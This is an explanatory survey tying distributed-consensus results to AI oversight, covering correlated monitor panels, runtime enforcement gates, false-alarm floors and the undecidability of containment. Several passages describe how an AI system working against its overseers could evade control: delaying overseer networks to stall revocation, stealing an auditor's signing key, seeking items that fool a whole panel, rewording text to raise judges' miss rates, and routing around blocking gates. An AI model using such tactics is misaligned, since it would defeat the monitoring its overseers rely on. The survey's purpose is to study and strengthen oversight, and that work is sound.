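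Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied two assumptions between these extremes. In the first, a limit on message delays always holds, but nobody knows what it is. In the second, the limit is known but holds only from some unknown moment onwards, and before then the network may delay or lose any message. They described the second as a game in which the adversary names the limit, the designer produces a protocol, and the adversary then chooses when the limit starts to hold.

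In a protocol that works under the second assumption, agreement is a safety property that holds at all times, even if the network never becomes reliable. If two machines decided differently, they would do so at a definite moment, and the network might become reliable immediately afterwards. The protocol would then have failed in a case where it was supposed to work. Deciding is a liveness property, which is guaranteed only when the network is reliable.

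A simplified version of their protocol for crashes shows how this works with five machines, up to two of which may crash. The machines take turns to lead. The leader looks for a value that at least three machines can accept, and sends all the machines a request to lock it. It decides on that value once three machines confirm the lock. A machine with a lock does not accept any other value unless it receives notice of a lock on another value that is at least as recent. To decide on a different value later, a leader would need three machines without a conflicting lock, but only two are left. If messages go missing, the leader gets too few confirmations, and another machine takes a turn. The group may make no progress for hours, but no two machines ever decide on different values. In the full protocol, the machines that are still running all decide within 24 rounds after the network settles.

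The number of machines needed to tolerate f faults depends on both the timing and the type of fault. For deterministic protocols, Dwork and colleagues give these minimums:

| Type of fault | Known limit on delays | Limit unknown, or holding only eventually | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | no minimum | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Lying, with signatures | no minimum | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Lying, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

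Signatures don't reduce the number of machines needed when the network can delay messages. Suppose there are three machines, A, B and C, and any one of them may lie or fall silent. If B were silent and the other two started with 0, A would eventually have to decide on 0 without hearing from B. Similarly, if A were silent and the other two started with 1, B would have to decide on 1. Now suppose A starts with 0, B starts with 1, and the network delays all messages between them. C lies, sending A signed messages that support 0 and B signed messages that support 1. A then decides on 0 and B decides on 1 before they can compare signatures.

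*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* won the 2007 Dijkstra Prize. DISC, a distributed computing conference, said in the prize citation that the paper gave practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems". *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) reports that most practical agreement systems are designed for networks that eventually stabilize.

### When part of the network is out of reach

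In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that a web service cannot combine consistency, availability and partition tolerance. *Brewer's Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2002) proved this, and the result is known as the CAP theorem. Consistency means that the servers together behave like a single up-to-date copy of the data. Availability means that every request to a working server eventually gets a response. Partition tolerance means that the other two properties hold even when the network loses messages between groups of servers.

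Suppose a shop has servers in London and Tokyo. While the link between them is down, the shop raises a price from $10 to $12 on the London server, and a customer then requests the price from the Tokyo server. The Tokyo server has exactly the same information it would have if the price had not changed. It can reply "$10", which is out of date, or wait, which may leave the customer without an answer for as long as the link is down.

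Designers can have any two of the three properties. A design that gives up availability can send all requests to one central server, which answers whenever the messages get through. Web caches give up consistency instead, returning a saved page that may be out of date. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) notes that researchers already knew of this tradeoff in the 1970s.

Like the 1985 result, the CAP theorem shows that a system cannot guarantee both a safety property and a liveness property. But the 1985 theorem assumes that every message arrives and a machine may crash, while the CAP theorem assumes that the machines keep running and messages may be lost. According to Gilbert and Lynch, the CAP theorem does not imply the 1985 result, nor does the 1985 result immediately imply the CAP theorem.

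The remedies differ too. The Tokyo server cannot learn what happened in London by flipping coins or reading a clock, but clocks can limit when it gives outdated answers. If replies have a known maximum delay, the server can wait that long and, if no reply arrives, treat a message as lost. It then gives outdated answers only when the network has lost a message. Gilbert and Lynch proved that without clocks, a service that always answers cannot guarantee even this, because it cannot distinguish a lost message from a late one.

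The protocols for unreliable networks are also subject to this limit. If five machines are split into groups of three and two, the group of three can continue to make decisions, but the group of two has to wait. Services that need no coordination are unaffected. For example, any server can return the first 100 digits of π without contacting the others.

### Giving up one assumption

Work on agreement continued after the 1985 theorem, because designers could see from its stated assumptions what they could change. Ben-Or gave up determinism, and Dwork and colleagues gave up the complete absence of timing limits. Others relaxed the goal. Gilbert and Lynch report that if machines may settle on up to k different values instead of one, they can always finish if and only if at most k − 1 of them crash. The systems that work are consistent with the theorem because they fall outside its scope, and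 their designers can say exactly which condition they rely on.

However, an opponent who controlled the network could prevent a stable period indefinitely, and the machines might never decide. Replacing an assumption therefore helps only if the opponent cannot break the new one.

### What carries over to overseeing AI

These theorems concern agreement between parties, not whether an action is harmful. An overseer with a single monitor has nobody to agree with, so the theorems do not limit that monitor. Lamport and colleagues chose not to define "bad plan", and pointed out that agreement cannot repair bad input. If a sensor gives a meaningless reading, a perfect protocol only ensures that every computer uses the same one. Several overseers could likewise agree on a wrong verdict. Whether voting among AI monitors makes verdicts more accurate is a separate question.

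The theorems matter when oversight is spread over several machines or institutions. Suppose an AI system sends its activity log to an auditor and a regulator, but might send each a different version. If both are known to be honest, they can compare logs, and any difference shows that the system sent different versions. If any one of the three might be lying, they face the three generals problem. When the auditor reports a different log, the regulator cannot tell whether the system or the auditor is responsible. Requiring the system to sign its logs solves this, because two contradictory signed logs prove that the system sent both. The auditor and regulator must still compare logs before acting, over a channel the system does not control. Lamport and colleagues note that two loyal generals cannot be guaranteed to agree if they can communicate only through traitors.

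The bounds also assume a limit on how many participants the opponent controls. A group of four servers can tolerate one that lies, but a capable AI system that finds a flaw in one server may find the same flaw in the other three. If it obtains the auditor's signing key, the auditor counts as a traitor even if its staff are honest.

Suppose instead that the AI system cannot control any of the overseers' servers but can slow the network between them. With a protocol like that of Dwork and colleagues, the system cannot make the overseers reach contradictory decisions, but it can stop them from deciding. Delay benefits the system if it keeps its permissions until the overseers agree to withdraw them, but only stops its own work if it needs a new decision for each important action.

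Losing contact with an AI system presents the same choice as the CAP theorem. Suppose the system runs at a remote site, and its overseers can withdraw its permission to act. If the link fails, the site cannot tell whether they have withdrawn it. The site may be designed to stop (fail closed), which could interrupt work the overseers still wanted, or to continue (fail open), which could mean doing something they have just forbidden. No design can both keep working through every loss of contact and always respect the latest decision. The overseers also cannot be sure what the site has done, so it is hard to confirm that a stop order was carried out.

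The site can make different choices for different functions. Gilbert and Lynch describe systems that balance consistency and availability differently for each function. A hospital's AI system that loses contact could stop ordering drugs but keep recording patients' heart rates, if its overseers would allow the recording whatever else they decided. Recording is then like reporting the digits of π, because the right response does not depend on news from elsewhere. The hard cases are actions that could do harm whether they continue without permission or stop, such as adjusting a patient's ventilator. For these, the overseers have to decide in advance which mistake would be worse.

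## Panels of monitors that can fail together

A panel of monitors might be wrong less often than any of its members. Suppose nine monitors each misjudge 10% of actions, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong only if at least five of them misjudge the same action, which happens about once in 1,100 actions. But if all nine always misjudge the same actions, the majority vote is wrong on 10% of actions, just like a single monitor.

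The detector bound also applies to panels. If all nine monitors read the same transcript, their vote depends only on that transcript, so it can't beat the best possible single monitor. Voting can still help if the monitors use their evidence poorly, as the language models in Xu's experiment did, or if they see different evidence.

### AI models as Byzantine replicas

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes running several AI models on the same input. Each model proposes an action, and the system acts only if enough of them agree. Under the n > 3f bound, a group of four can tolerate one faulty or deceptive model, using about four times the computation of a single model.

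In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, a self-driving car has five decision modules. If one module mistakes a plastic bag for a person and votes to brake, the other four outvote it. A module that was alone in recognising a real person would also be outvoted, and deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that voting can miss a hazard only one module detects.

The guarantee also depends on the limit f. As deVadoss and Artzt point out, it no longer holds if a single flaw affects more than f models at once, and models that share a mistaken objective could all agree on a bad decision. The Space Shuttle had a similar weakness because its four main computers ran the same software, so its designers added a fifth with separately written software. For AI, deVadoss and Artzt recommend models with different designs, training data and vendors, but they do not test whether this keeps simultaneous failures within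 the limit. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) reports experiments in which a related method preserved the abilities of honest agents on tasks with checkable answers, but honest agents can also make the same mistakes as each other.

### Different authors, same mistakes

Engineers had already tried the same remedy with ordinary software. Separate teams wrote the same program, and a majority vote decided the output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million tests.

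Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Some shared faults were subtle. For example, four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is not always true when a computer rounds numbers. Knight and Leveson cautioned that other programs might behave differently, and that voting could still be worthwhile even if it was less reliable than the theory predicted.

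In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. Of the programs they generated, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of the million test cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed.

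Voting among several programs helps less when one model writes them all. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when the same model wrote all five.

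Testing cannot easily show that rare failures are independent. If two monitors each fail once in 10,000 actions and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same action once in 100 million. An overseer would need about 300 million tests without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

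### Shared errors among language models

Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from each of two public leaderboards. They considered only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
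|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more of their errors. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Within groups of similar accuracy, the more capable models were more similar to models from other developers. Their measure of similarity uses the probability that each model gives to every answer. It is 0 if two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher if they agree more.

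Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A monitor may therefore be too lenient towards a system that resembles it. These results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that proving the cause would require making models less similar without making them less capable.

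### How many votes a panel is worth

Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The error rate averaged over n judges then varies as much as it would for a smaller number of independent judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

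Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine models from seven families made the same errors when judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The answer counted as correct, however, was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

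Other panels show a similar loss. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) studied 32 models on tasks like Kohli's. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked newer models which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

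| Panel | Error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 judges (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| 32 judges (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*) | not given | 2.0–2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 frontier and 5 weaker open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

More effective votes do not always mean better decisions. The mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of the general questions, while the three strong models reached 93.3%. On a set of safety questions, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

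An average correlation also does not show which judges fail together. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in one group of judges, the average correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

### Listing what can fail together

Distributed computing describes such groups with a fail-prone system, which is a list of sets of participants chosen so that all the faulty participants on any occasion belong to one of the sets. The assumption that any f participants may fail is the special case that lists every set of size f. *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1997) explains that a simple limit on the number of failures can be misleading, because an attacker who breaks into one server may find it easier to break into others in the same place, under the same management or with the same software.

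In 2000, Hirt and Maurer's *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* applied the same idea to computations on secret data held by several parties. If corrupted parties only pool what they see, perfect security is possible exactly when no two of the listed sets together cover all the parties. If they may also lie, no three sets may cover them. For data copied across servers on a network with no limit on delays, Malkhi and Reiter required that no four sets cover all the servers. When the only limit is that at most f of the n parties or servers are corrupted, these conditions become n > 2f, n > 3f and n > 4f.

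Suppose every monitor on a fact-checking panel judges the same action, the check has a definite right answer, and monitors outside the faulty set always give it. The overseer can have a rule that never approves a bad action (safe) and never blocks a good one (live) only if no two of the listed faulty sets together include every monitor on the panel.

To see why, suppose that every monitor is in F or G. In one situation the action is good, and the monitors in F wrongly reject it while the rest approve it. In another the action is bad, and the monitors in G that are outside F wrongly approve it while the rest reject it. Every monitor outside F is in G, so the verdicts are identical in both situations, and any rule based on them gets one situation wrong.

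If no two listed sets together cover the panel, the following rule works: the panel approves an action unless one listed set contains every monitor that approves it.

- **Bad actions.** Only faulty monitors approve a bad action, and they all belong to one listed set, so the rule blocks it.
- **Good actions.** Everyone outside the faulty set approves a good action. If these approvers all belonged to a single listed set, that set and the faulty one would together cover the panel, so the rule lets the action through.

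### Nine monitors

Suppose an AI system reports that it has deleted a customer's data, and nine monitors check this before the company confirms it to the customer. They come from three model families, A, B and C. In each family, one monitor reads the system's activity log, one reads the storage provider's records, and one reads the results of a fresh search. Any one family and any one source may fail together. For example, if family A and the activity log fail, five monitors may be wrong:

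| | Activity log | Storage records | Fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | may be wrong | may be wrong | may be wrong |
| Family B | may be wrong | right | right |
| Family C | may be wrong | right | right |

If five of nine monitors can fail together, a majority vote could confirm a deletion that never happened. Requiring six votes would prevent this, but only the four working monitors might confirm a real deletion. No threshold can therefore rule out false confirmations and also guarantee that real deletions are confirmed.

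Giving the monitors different weights doesn't help either. There are nine ways to choose a family and a source, and each monitor is in the faulty group in five of them, so on average the faulty group has 5/9 of the total weight and the remaining monitors have 4/9. A threshold would have to be above 5/9 of the total to be safe and at most 4/9 to be live.

The rule based on the list succeeds because no two listed sets together cover the panel, since two families and two sources include at most eight of the nine monitors. The rule confirms the deletion unless one family and one source together account for every "yes". So it rejects the five wrong "yes" votes if the data is still there, and accepts the four correct ones if the data is gone. Even three "yes" votes are enough if they come from three different families reading three different sources, because at most two of them can be wrong.

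### What belongs on the list

The rule depends on an accurate list of which monitors could fail together. If two sources could fail along with one family, two of the listed sets would cover the panel, and no rule could be both safe and live. If all nine monitors read only the activity log, a false log could mislead the whole panel, no matter how many model families it included. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports that monitors reading the same evidence fail together, so independent sources matter more than the number of votes.

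A complicated panel may need a very long list of the sets of monitors that can fail together. Hirt (2016) notes in *Compact Adversary Structures* that the number of sets in a natural list can grow exponentially with the number of parties. Knowing which sets to include is a larger problem. Overseers can start by grouping monitors that share models, training data or evidence, then add any joint failures they observe in tests. But a test reveals only the failures that its questions cause. In Kohli's experiment the whole panel was wrong on about 5% of items, and a system working against its overseers would look for more such items.

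If two listed sets together include every monitor on the panel, but neither does alone, the overseer can still be safe by requiring every monitor to approve. A single faulty monitor can then block a good action. If the whole panel can be wrong together, unanimous approval is not enough. The overseer then has to refuse every such action or add a check that does not share the panel's weaknesses, such as a monitor with access to information the others lack.

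## Which rules a monitor can enforce while a system runs

Two restrictions each make some rules unenforceable, even for a panel of monitors that never makes a mistake. The panel must decide whether to allow an action before the system takes the next one, and it sees only the current run, not what the system would have done with different inputs.

### Halting at the first bad step

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examined monitors that watch a single run and can only stop the system when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and the file permissions of an operating system work this way. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because any rule it enforces must meet three conditions:

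1. The rule judges each run on its own, because the monitor sees no other runs.
2. A run can't break the rule for a while and put things right later, because the monitor can't know whether the later steps will happen.
3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to reject a bad run at some point.

Liveness properties such as "nobody waits forever for the printer" fail the third condition.

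Schneider described enforceable rules with security automata, which are simple machines that move between states as the system acts. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the system and stops the system at the first step for which the automaton has no move. For the rule "no message is sent after the secret file is read", two states are enough:

| Current state | System reads the file | System sends a message | Any other step |
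|---|---|---|---|
| File not yet read | change to "file read" | no change | no change |
| File read | no change | no move, so stop the system | no change |

Suppose an agent sends a message, reads the file, does a calculation and then tries to send another message. The automaton allows the first message and changes state when the agent reads the file. The calculation does not change the state, and the monitor stops the agent before it sends the second message. The monitor needs to store only one bit, however long the run is.

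This automaton enforces the intended rule only if its definition of "send" includes every way a message can leave the system. Schneider warned that some of these may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The monitor also needs complete mediation, and the system must not be able to alter the monitor's state.

A monitor that works by stopping the system still cannot enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the system stops, so stopping it cannot keep a wait under ten seconds. If the rule counted the system's own steps instead of seconds, the monitor could enforce it.

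### Delaying and inserting actions

A monitor that can do more than halt the system can enforce more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studied edit automata, which are monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. Such a monitor can simulate a series of actions and carry them out for real only once the series turns out to be acceptable, similar to how databases handle transactions.

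The rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation isn't a safety property, so a monitor that can only halt the system must either stop legitimate payments or risk unconfirmed ones. An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the payment and everything after it until the confirmation arrives, then releasing them in order. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never goes out, so the rule still holds.

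Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce every reasonable "renewal property", a rule under which an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to a point at which everything so far is acceptable. The rule "every file that is opened is eventually closed" is not a renewal property. A program could open the second file before closing the first, open the third before closing the second, and so on forever. It would eventually close every file but always have at least one open, so the monitor would never find a safe point at which to release anything.

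The method also works only on actions that the monitor can fake. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) applies delayed release to AI agents that run commands on a computer. The system runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system and holds back its network requests. It makes the command's file changes permanent and forwards the requests only if the policy permits everything the command did.

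Tether also tracks which files contain sensitive data, so it can enforce a more precise rule than "no messages after reading". In one example, Tether allows an agent to upload a status report but refuses the same command after the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them, which causes some false alarms.

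On two sets of coding tasks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. That scope excludes attacks through systems that Tether doesn't trace, such as databases, and attacks whose harm lies only in the meaning of what the agent writes.

### Rules that compare several runs

Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when its user is free, but why the user is busy must not affect which times it offers. The user has a confidential job interview on Monday and is free on Tuesday and Wednesday. The assistant offers Tuesday. That offer is acceptable by itself, and breaks the rule only if the assistant would have offered Wednesday had the interview been an ordinary meeting.

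Clarkson and Schneider (2009) coined the term "hyperproperty" in *Hyperproperties* for rules that apply to the whole set of runs a system could produce. Many rules about information flow are hyperproperties, including one against the leaks between customers that Xu studied. A limit on the average response time over all runs is also a hyperproperty, because whether one slow response is acceptable depends on the others.

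Halting a system cannot make it violate a safety property, but it can make it violate a hyperproperty. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If a monitor stopped every run whose output differed from the secret, the remaining runs would always reveal it.

The scheduling example comes from *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026). They proved that a monitor detects no violations of such a rule if it judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm. As with leaks between customers, no single run can prove a violation, so the monitor can't flag any run without risking a false alarm. It could block every message after the assistant has read the reasons, but this would also block legitimate offers.

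In an experiment, nine language models approved nearly every individual action in a pair of runs that together violated a rule, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs in this way. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) reviews methods for doing so.

An overseer could give the assistant two calendars with the same free times but different reasons for the busy ones. If the assistant chooses partly at random, a single difference between its offers could be due to chance, so the overseer needs enough runs to compare how often each offer occurs. The detector bound limits what that comparison can reveal.

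### When nobody can undo an action

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studied AI agents that take actions nobody can reverse, such as sending emails and transferring money. A gate inspects each action before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it. Ray requires that the gate never let the agent break a given rule and never interfere with a run that obeys the rule.

Suppose the gate receives reliable facts and the rule permits at least one run. The gate can then meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can recognise the permitted histories with its memory. For example, a gate can limit transfers to $1,000 per recipient per day by keeping a daily total for each recipient. After transfers of $600 and $300 to the same person on the same day, it would block a transfer of $200 but allow one of $100.

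This gate cannot enforce the rule that a confirmation must follow every payment. If it blocks the first payment, it interferes with runs in which the confirmation would have followed, but if it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come. Edit automata avoid this problem by delaying the payment, but the gate has to decide immediately. Ray proved that the gate cannot enforce any rule that is not a safety property, even if it can replace actions or make random choices.

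A rule can also be hard to check before anyone uses it. Ray proved that if rules may use two counters that can go up and down, no program can always determine whether a rule would ever block anything. For simpler rules, such as spending limits and bans on sending messages after the user has revoked permission, a program can always determine this.

### The floor under false alarms

"Never email personal information to an unapproved recipient" is a safety property, but a gate can't look up whether an email contains personal information. It has to rely on a judge, usually a language model that gives each action a risk score, and the judge will sometimes be wrong.

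The detector bound limits the sum of the judge's false alarm and miss rates. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the lowest possible false alarm rate for each miss rate an overseer might accept. The best rule is to rank observations by how much more likely each is under a harmful action than under a harmless one, then block from the top down until the miss rate is low enough. No other rule or combination of judges can do better with the same information.

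In the earlier example, the monitor counts only the outside connections a system makes. Suppose the overseer wants to miss at most 5% of harmful tasks. Blocking every task with at least one connection catches only 40% of the harmful ones. To catch 95%, the overseer must also block a random 55 out of every 60 tasks with no connections. Together, these two rules block 94% of harmless tasks.

This floor assumes that blocking an action does not change what the agent does next. In Ray's example, two agents take two steps each, and the judge's score carries no information. Each agent's first action is harmful 10% of the time. If the first action is allowed, the second is always harmless, so the two agents' logs look the same when no gate is in use. But if the gate blocks the first action, one agent still acts harmlessly, while the other proposes a harmful second action 10% of the time.

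An overseer who accepts no risk must block the first agent's first action and the second agent's first two actions. On average this blocks 0.9 harmless actions per run for the first agent and 1.8 for the second. The overseer cannot determine from the old logs which figure applies.

Ray found such effects in an experiment where outsiders tried to manipulate an agent. The attacks succeeded in 4.7% of 949 runs without a gate and in 0.4% with a strict one. But the strict gate blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, a more permissive gate prevented 29 attacks that had succeeded without it, while 22 others succeeded only with the gate in place. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise reports that agents find other unsafe paths after a guard blocks a direct violation. An overseer therefore has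 to test the agent with the gate running to find out how well the gate works.

### Why blocking everything always passes

Ray also describes a way to certify that a particular judge will rarely miss a harmful action. The overseer chooses a permitted miss rate δ and has the judge score n examples of violations. The blocking threshold is the kth lowest score, where k is δ(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 examples and a permitted rate of 5%, k is 5, so the gate blocks any action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest violation.

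With 17 examples and a permitted miss rate of 5%, δ(n + 1) is only 0.9, so k is 0. That is too few examples to justify any threshold, so the gate has to block everything. This happened to all 23 judges in Ray's tests, which used about half of a set of 35 violations for each calibration. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

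A monitor that blocks everything always satisfies the certificate, because the certificate limits only the chance that a harmful action gets through. Schneider had noted a similar problem with safety properties. A monitor can enforce any of them by enforcing a stricter one, and the strictest permits no runs at all. A certificate is therefore of little use to an overseer without the monitor's false alarm rate.

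The overseer needs more calibration examples for longer tasks. To keep the total risk over 20 actions at 5%, the overseer can set a miss rate of 0.25% per action, but then needs at least 399 examples before the gate can allow any action. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids this increase, but the example tasks must then resemble future tasks as a whole.

In either case, the certificate assumes that future violations will resemble the examples, and an adversary has an incentive to make them different. Ray found that changing the text shown to the judges substantially raised the miss rates of most judges tested.

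### Ten harmful actions in a million

False alarms matter most when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an AI system takes 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor detects 99% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The monitor will catch about ten harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, reviewing them takes more than 800 hours.

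| False alarm rate | False alarms | Harmful actions caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch only 0.1 more harmful actions. The share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate and on how common harmful actions are (the base rate). A system working against its overseers might act harmfully only rarely, which would make that share even smaller.

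*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce 1,000,000 log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. Even if the software detected every intrusion, a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless entries would mean that only 66% of alarms were real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, about 2% would be real.

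There were no experiments on how people respond to false alarms from such software, so Axelsson relied on studies of control rooms in places like power stations and paper mills. These suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

### What can reduce the false alarms

Better information can lower the floor, but only if the judge can use it. For each of 123 actions, Ray showed judges two versions that were identical except that the instruction came from the user in one and from an untrusted source in the other. A judge that saw only the action could not have told them apart. When the judges also saw the source, one with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and one with half a billion in none, with ties in all the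 other pairs.

A monitor could also use an agent's internal states. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of four open models to predict whether their next action would be unauthorised. It flagged 84–98% of violations, depending on the model, but also 7–14% of authorised actions of the same kind. Monitors that read the agent's text did about as well or slightly better at that point, because the agent had already written out its plan. At these false alarm rates, either method would be practical only for the few actions that need authorisation.

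A second reviewer can remove many of the remaining false alarms. Suppose it also detects 99% of harmful actions and wrongly confirms 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's. The 10,000 false alarms then fall to about 100, and the two stages together still catch about 9.8 of the ten harmful actions on average. If the two tend to make the same errors, as members of a panel often do, most of the 10,000 remain. A second reviewer therefore helps most when it can consult a source the first monitor did not, such as the user or a separate record.

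Fayyazi and colleagues tested a version of this. The first time their classifier flagged an action in a run, the system adjusted the model's internal state and had it try again. It sent later flagged actions to a simulated approver that always applied the right rule. When they restarted runs from just before a violation, the share that led to a violation fell from 70% to 9% for the model Gemma-4, and the agent still completed its authorised work. The improvement persisted when a language model replaced the simulated approver and referred unclear cases to a person, who saw 25% of the requests.

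Narrower rules can eliminate a whole class of false alarms. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied agents that change database records that others may update while the agent is planning. For example, an agent may be about to publish a dataset that has passed its checks. Publishing is still safe if someone adds an audit note in the meantime, but not if the data fails a new check.

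One study compared three rules for blocking an agent, using 1,600 harmless changes. A rule that blocks the agent if anything has changed blocked it every time, and one that blocks it if the record has a new version number blocked it 80% of the time. A rule that rechecks the specific conditions for safety never blocked it. In a larger set of tests that included dangerous changes, none of the three rules allowed an unsafe action.

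The third rule works because someone has stated in advance what makes each action safe. Zheng and colleagues also tested it on five hazards its conditions did not cover, and it missed all five.

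## What a weaker evaluator can certify about a more capable system

An overseer deciding whether to run a system must judge whether it will ever do harm, which is harder than checking a single action, as a monitor does. One well-known argument holds that nobody can make this judgment for a sufficiently capable AI system, because of a limit that applies to all computer programs.

### No program can judge every program

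In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) extended this result to the problem of determining whether a program will harm humans.

No program can tell, for every program and input, whether running that program on that input would harm people. Suppose such a program existed, called Harm. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so Harm's answer would reveal whether T halts. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T and I.

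Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the argument. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, and it is easy to check, for example, whether a program has fewer than 1,000 lines. Alfonseca and colleagues add that "displays superintelligence" is also a property of what a program does, so people may not know when such a machine has arrived.

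The result for programs in general extends to AI if a superintelligent machine could run any program, takes the state of the world as its input, and has at least one harmful action available. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can always contain such a machine, where containing it means blocking it when it would do harm and allowing it to run otherwise.

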